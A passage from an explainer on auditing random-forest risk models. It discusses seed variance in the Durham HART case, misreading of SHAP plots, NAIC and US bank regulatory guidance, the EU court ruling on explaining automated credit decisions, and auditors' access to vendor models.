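One of Urwin's case studies shows how much can depend on the seed. The forest gave a suspect 248 votes for high risk, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. The forecast was high risk, but the police did not arrest the suspect again in the next two years. If the votes are independent draws, the standard deviation of the difference between the first two counts is

$$\sqrt{248 + 242} \approx 22 \text{ votes},$$

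so a lead of six votes is well within the noise. A forest regrown with another seed would have about a two-in-five chance of choosing moderate risk, the category that opened the way to Checkpoint.

To measure how much the random seed affects results across a whole table, the auditor trains perhaps 20 forests with different seeds and counts the people whose category changes. Staff can review by hand the cases where the trees' votes were close. The auditor also trains a second set of forests on random subsets of people instead of rows, to see how much the rankings, curves and group gaps depend on who was in the training data.

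A forest also goes out of date. Urwin suggested rebuilding it regularly because crime patterns were changing. According to Police Professional, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because constantly refining and refreshing it under proper ethical and legal oversight took too many resources.

### Writing for people who will misread the plots

Even specialists find explanation plots difficult. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP and additive-model plots. The participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

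An auditor can test a draft by asking a few intended readers a question with a known answer. For example, the auditor could ask whether a higher income would further lower the predicted risk of loan F, which has an income credit of −0.469. It would not, because the forest already predicts a risk of zero. If readers get this wrong, a sentence stating what happens when the income changes will serve them better than a bar chart.

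The report should give the exact version of the forest and software, the rows used for each figure, the method and settings of each explanation, and the range of results across random seeds. It should also include the checks that found a problem or were inconclusive. Oswald and colleagues propose ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms that adds questions a purely statistical report would miss, such as whether a human officer keeps the final decision and how suspects learn that an algorithm was used.

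### What authorities ask for in 2026

In the United States, the most detailed requests concern insurance. State regulators approve many insurance prices, and their national association, the NAIC, has published a list of information to request about forests and boosted trees used in car and home insurance. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) ranks each item from 1 (needed to begin a review) to 4 (needed only for serious concerns). Level 1 includes the number of trees, the sampling settings, the maximum depth, an importance plot with its method, and at least one effect plot for every feature. Level 2 includes five to ten sample records with enough detail for the regulator to reproduce the predictions.

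The list is a good start, but parts of it suit boosted trees better than forests. It calls a depth of eight or more extremely high, while HART's trees must be at least 13 levels deep. It also asks for a plot showing that the error falls with every added tree, although adding a single random tree can easily raise a forest's error. It describes correlation between features as less of a problem for trees than for linear models. That is reasonable for predictions but not for importance scores, though the appendix mentions that correlation can lower them. The list of features the company tried and rejected is only at level 4, so a regulator may never see it.

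The appendix lists proxies for protected features as a reason for closer inspection but does not prescribe a test. The NAIC's staff review models for states on request but do not separately analyze correlation with unlawful characteristics or unequal effects on groups, according to its *Model Review Manual* (2025). That work falls to the states, some of which have their own requirements, such as Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, which names random forests.

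On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers statistical models and non-generative, non-agentic AI, including random forests. It describes good practice as validation by independent experts, comparison of predictions with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*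 (2026).

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people affected by an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month, because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible for processing the data, here Dun & Bradstreet, must explain which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision.

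Handing over the algorithm, such as a printout of 509 trees, does not meet this duty. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. For a forest, a counterfactual or the person's own ICE curve would show this, but a list of Shapley values would not.

### Access to the model and the data

A model's supplier can make its plots look neutral, so an audit can't rely on the supplier's plots alone. The auditor needs to run the forest on rows they choose and to see the training data and the code that prepared it. The civil-war errors came to light because the researchers had published their code.

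Commercial suppliers often refuse such access. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to validate the product and monitor its results. The bank can compare predictions with outcomes and change one input at a time, but it cannot check for leakage or refit the forest without a proxy. Under the EU court's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An auditor can likewise propose access under a confidentiality agreement, with a published report that states which checks the supplier did not allow.
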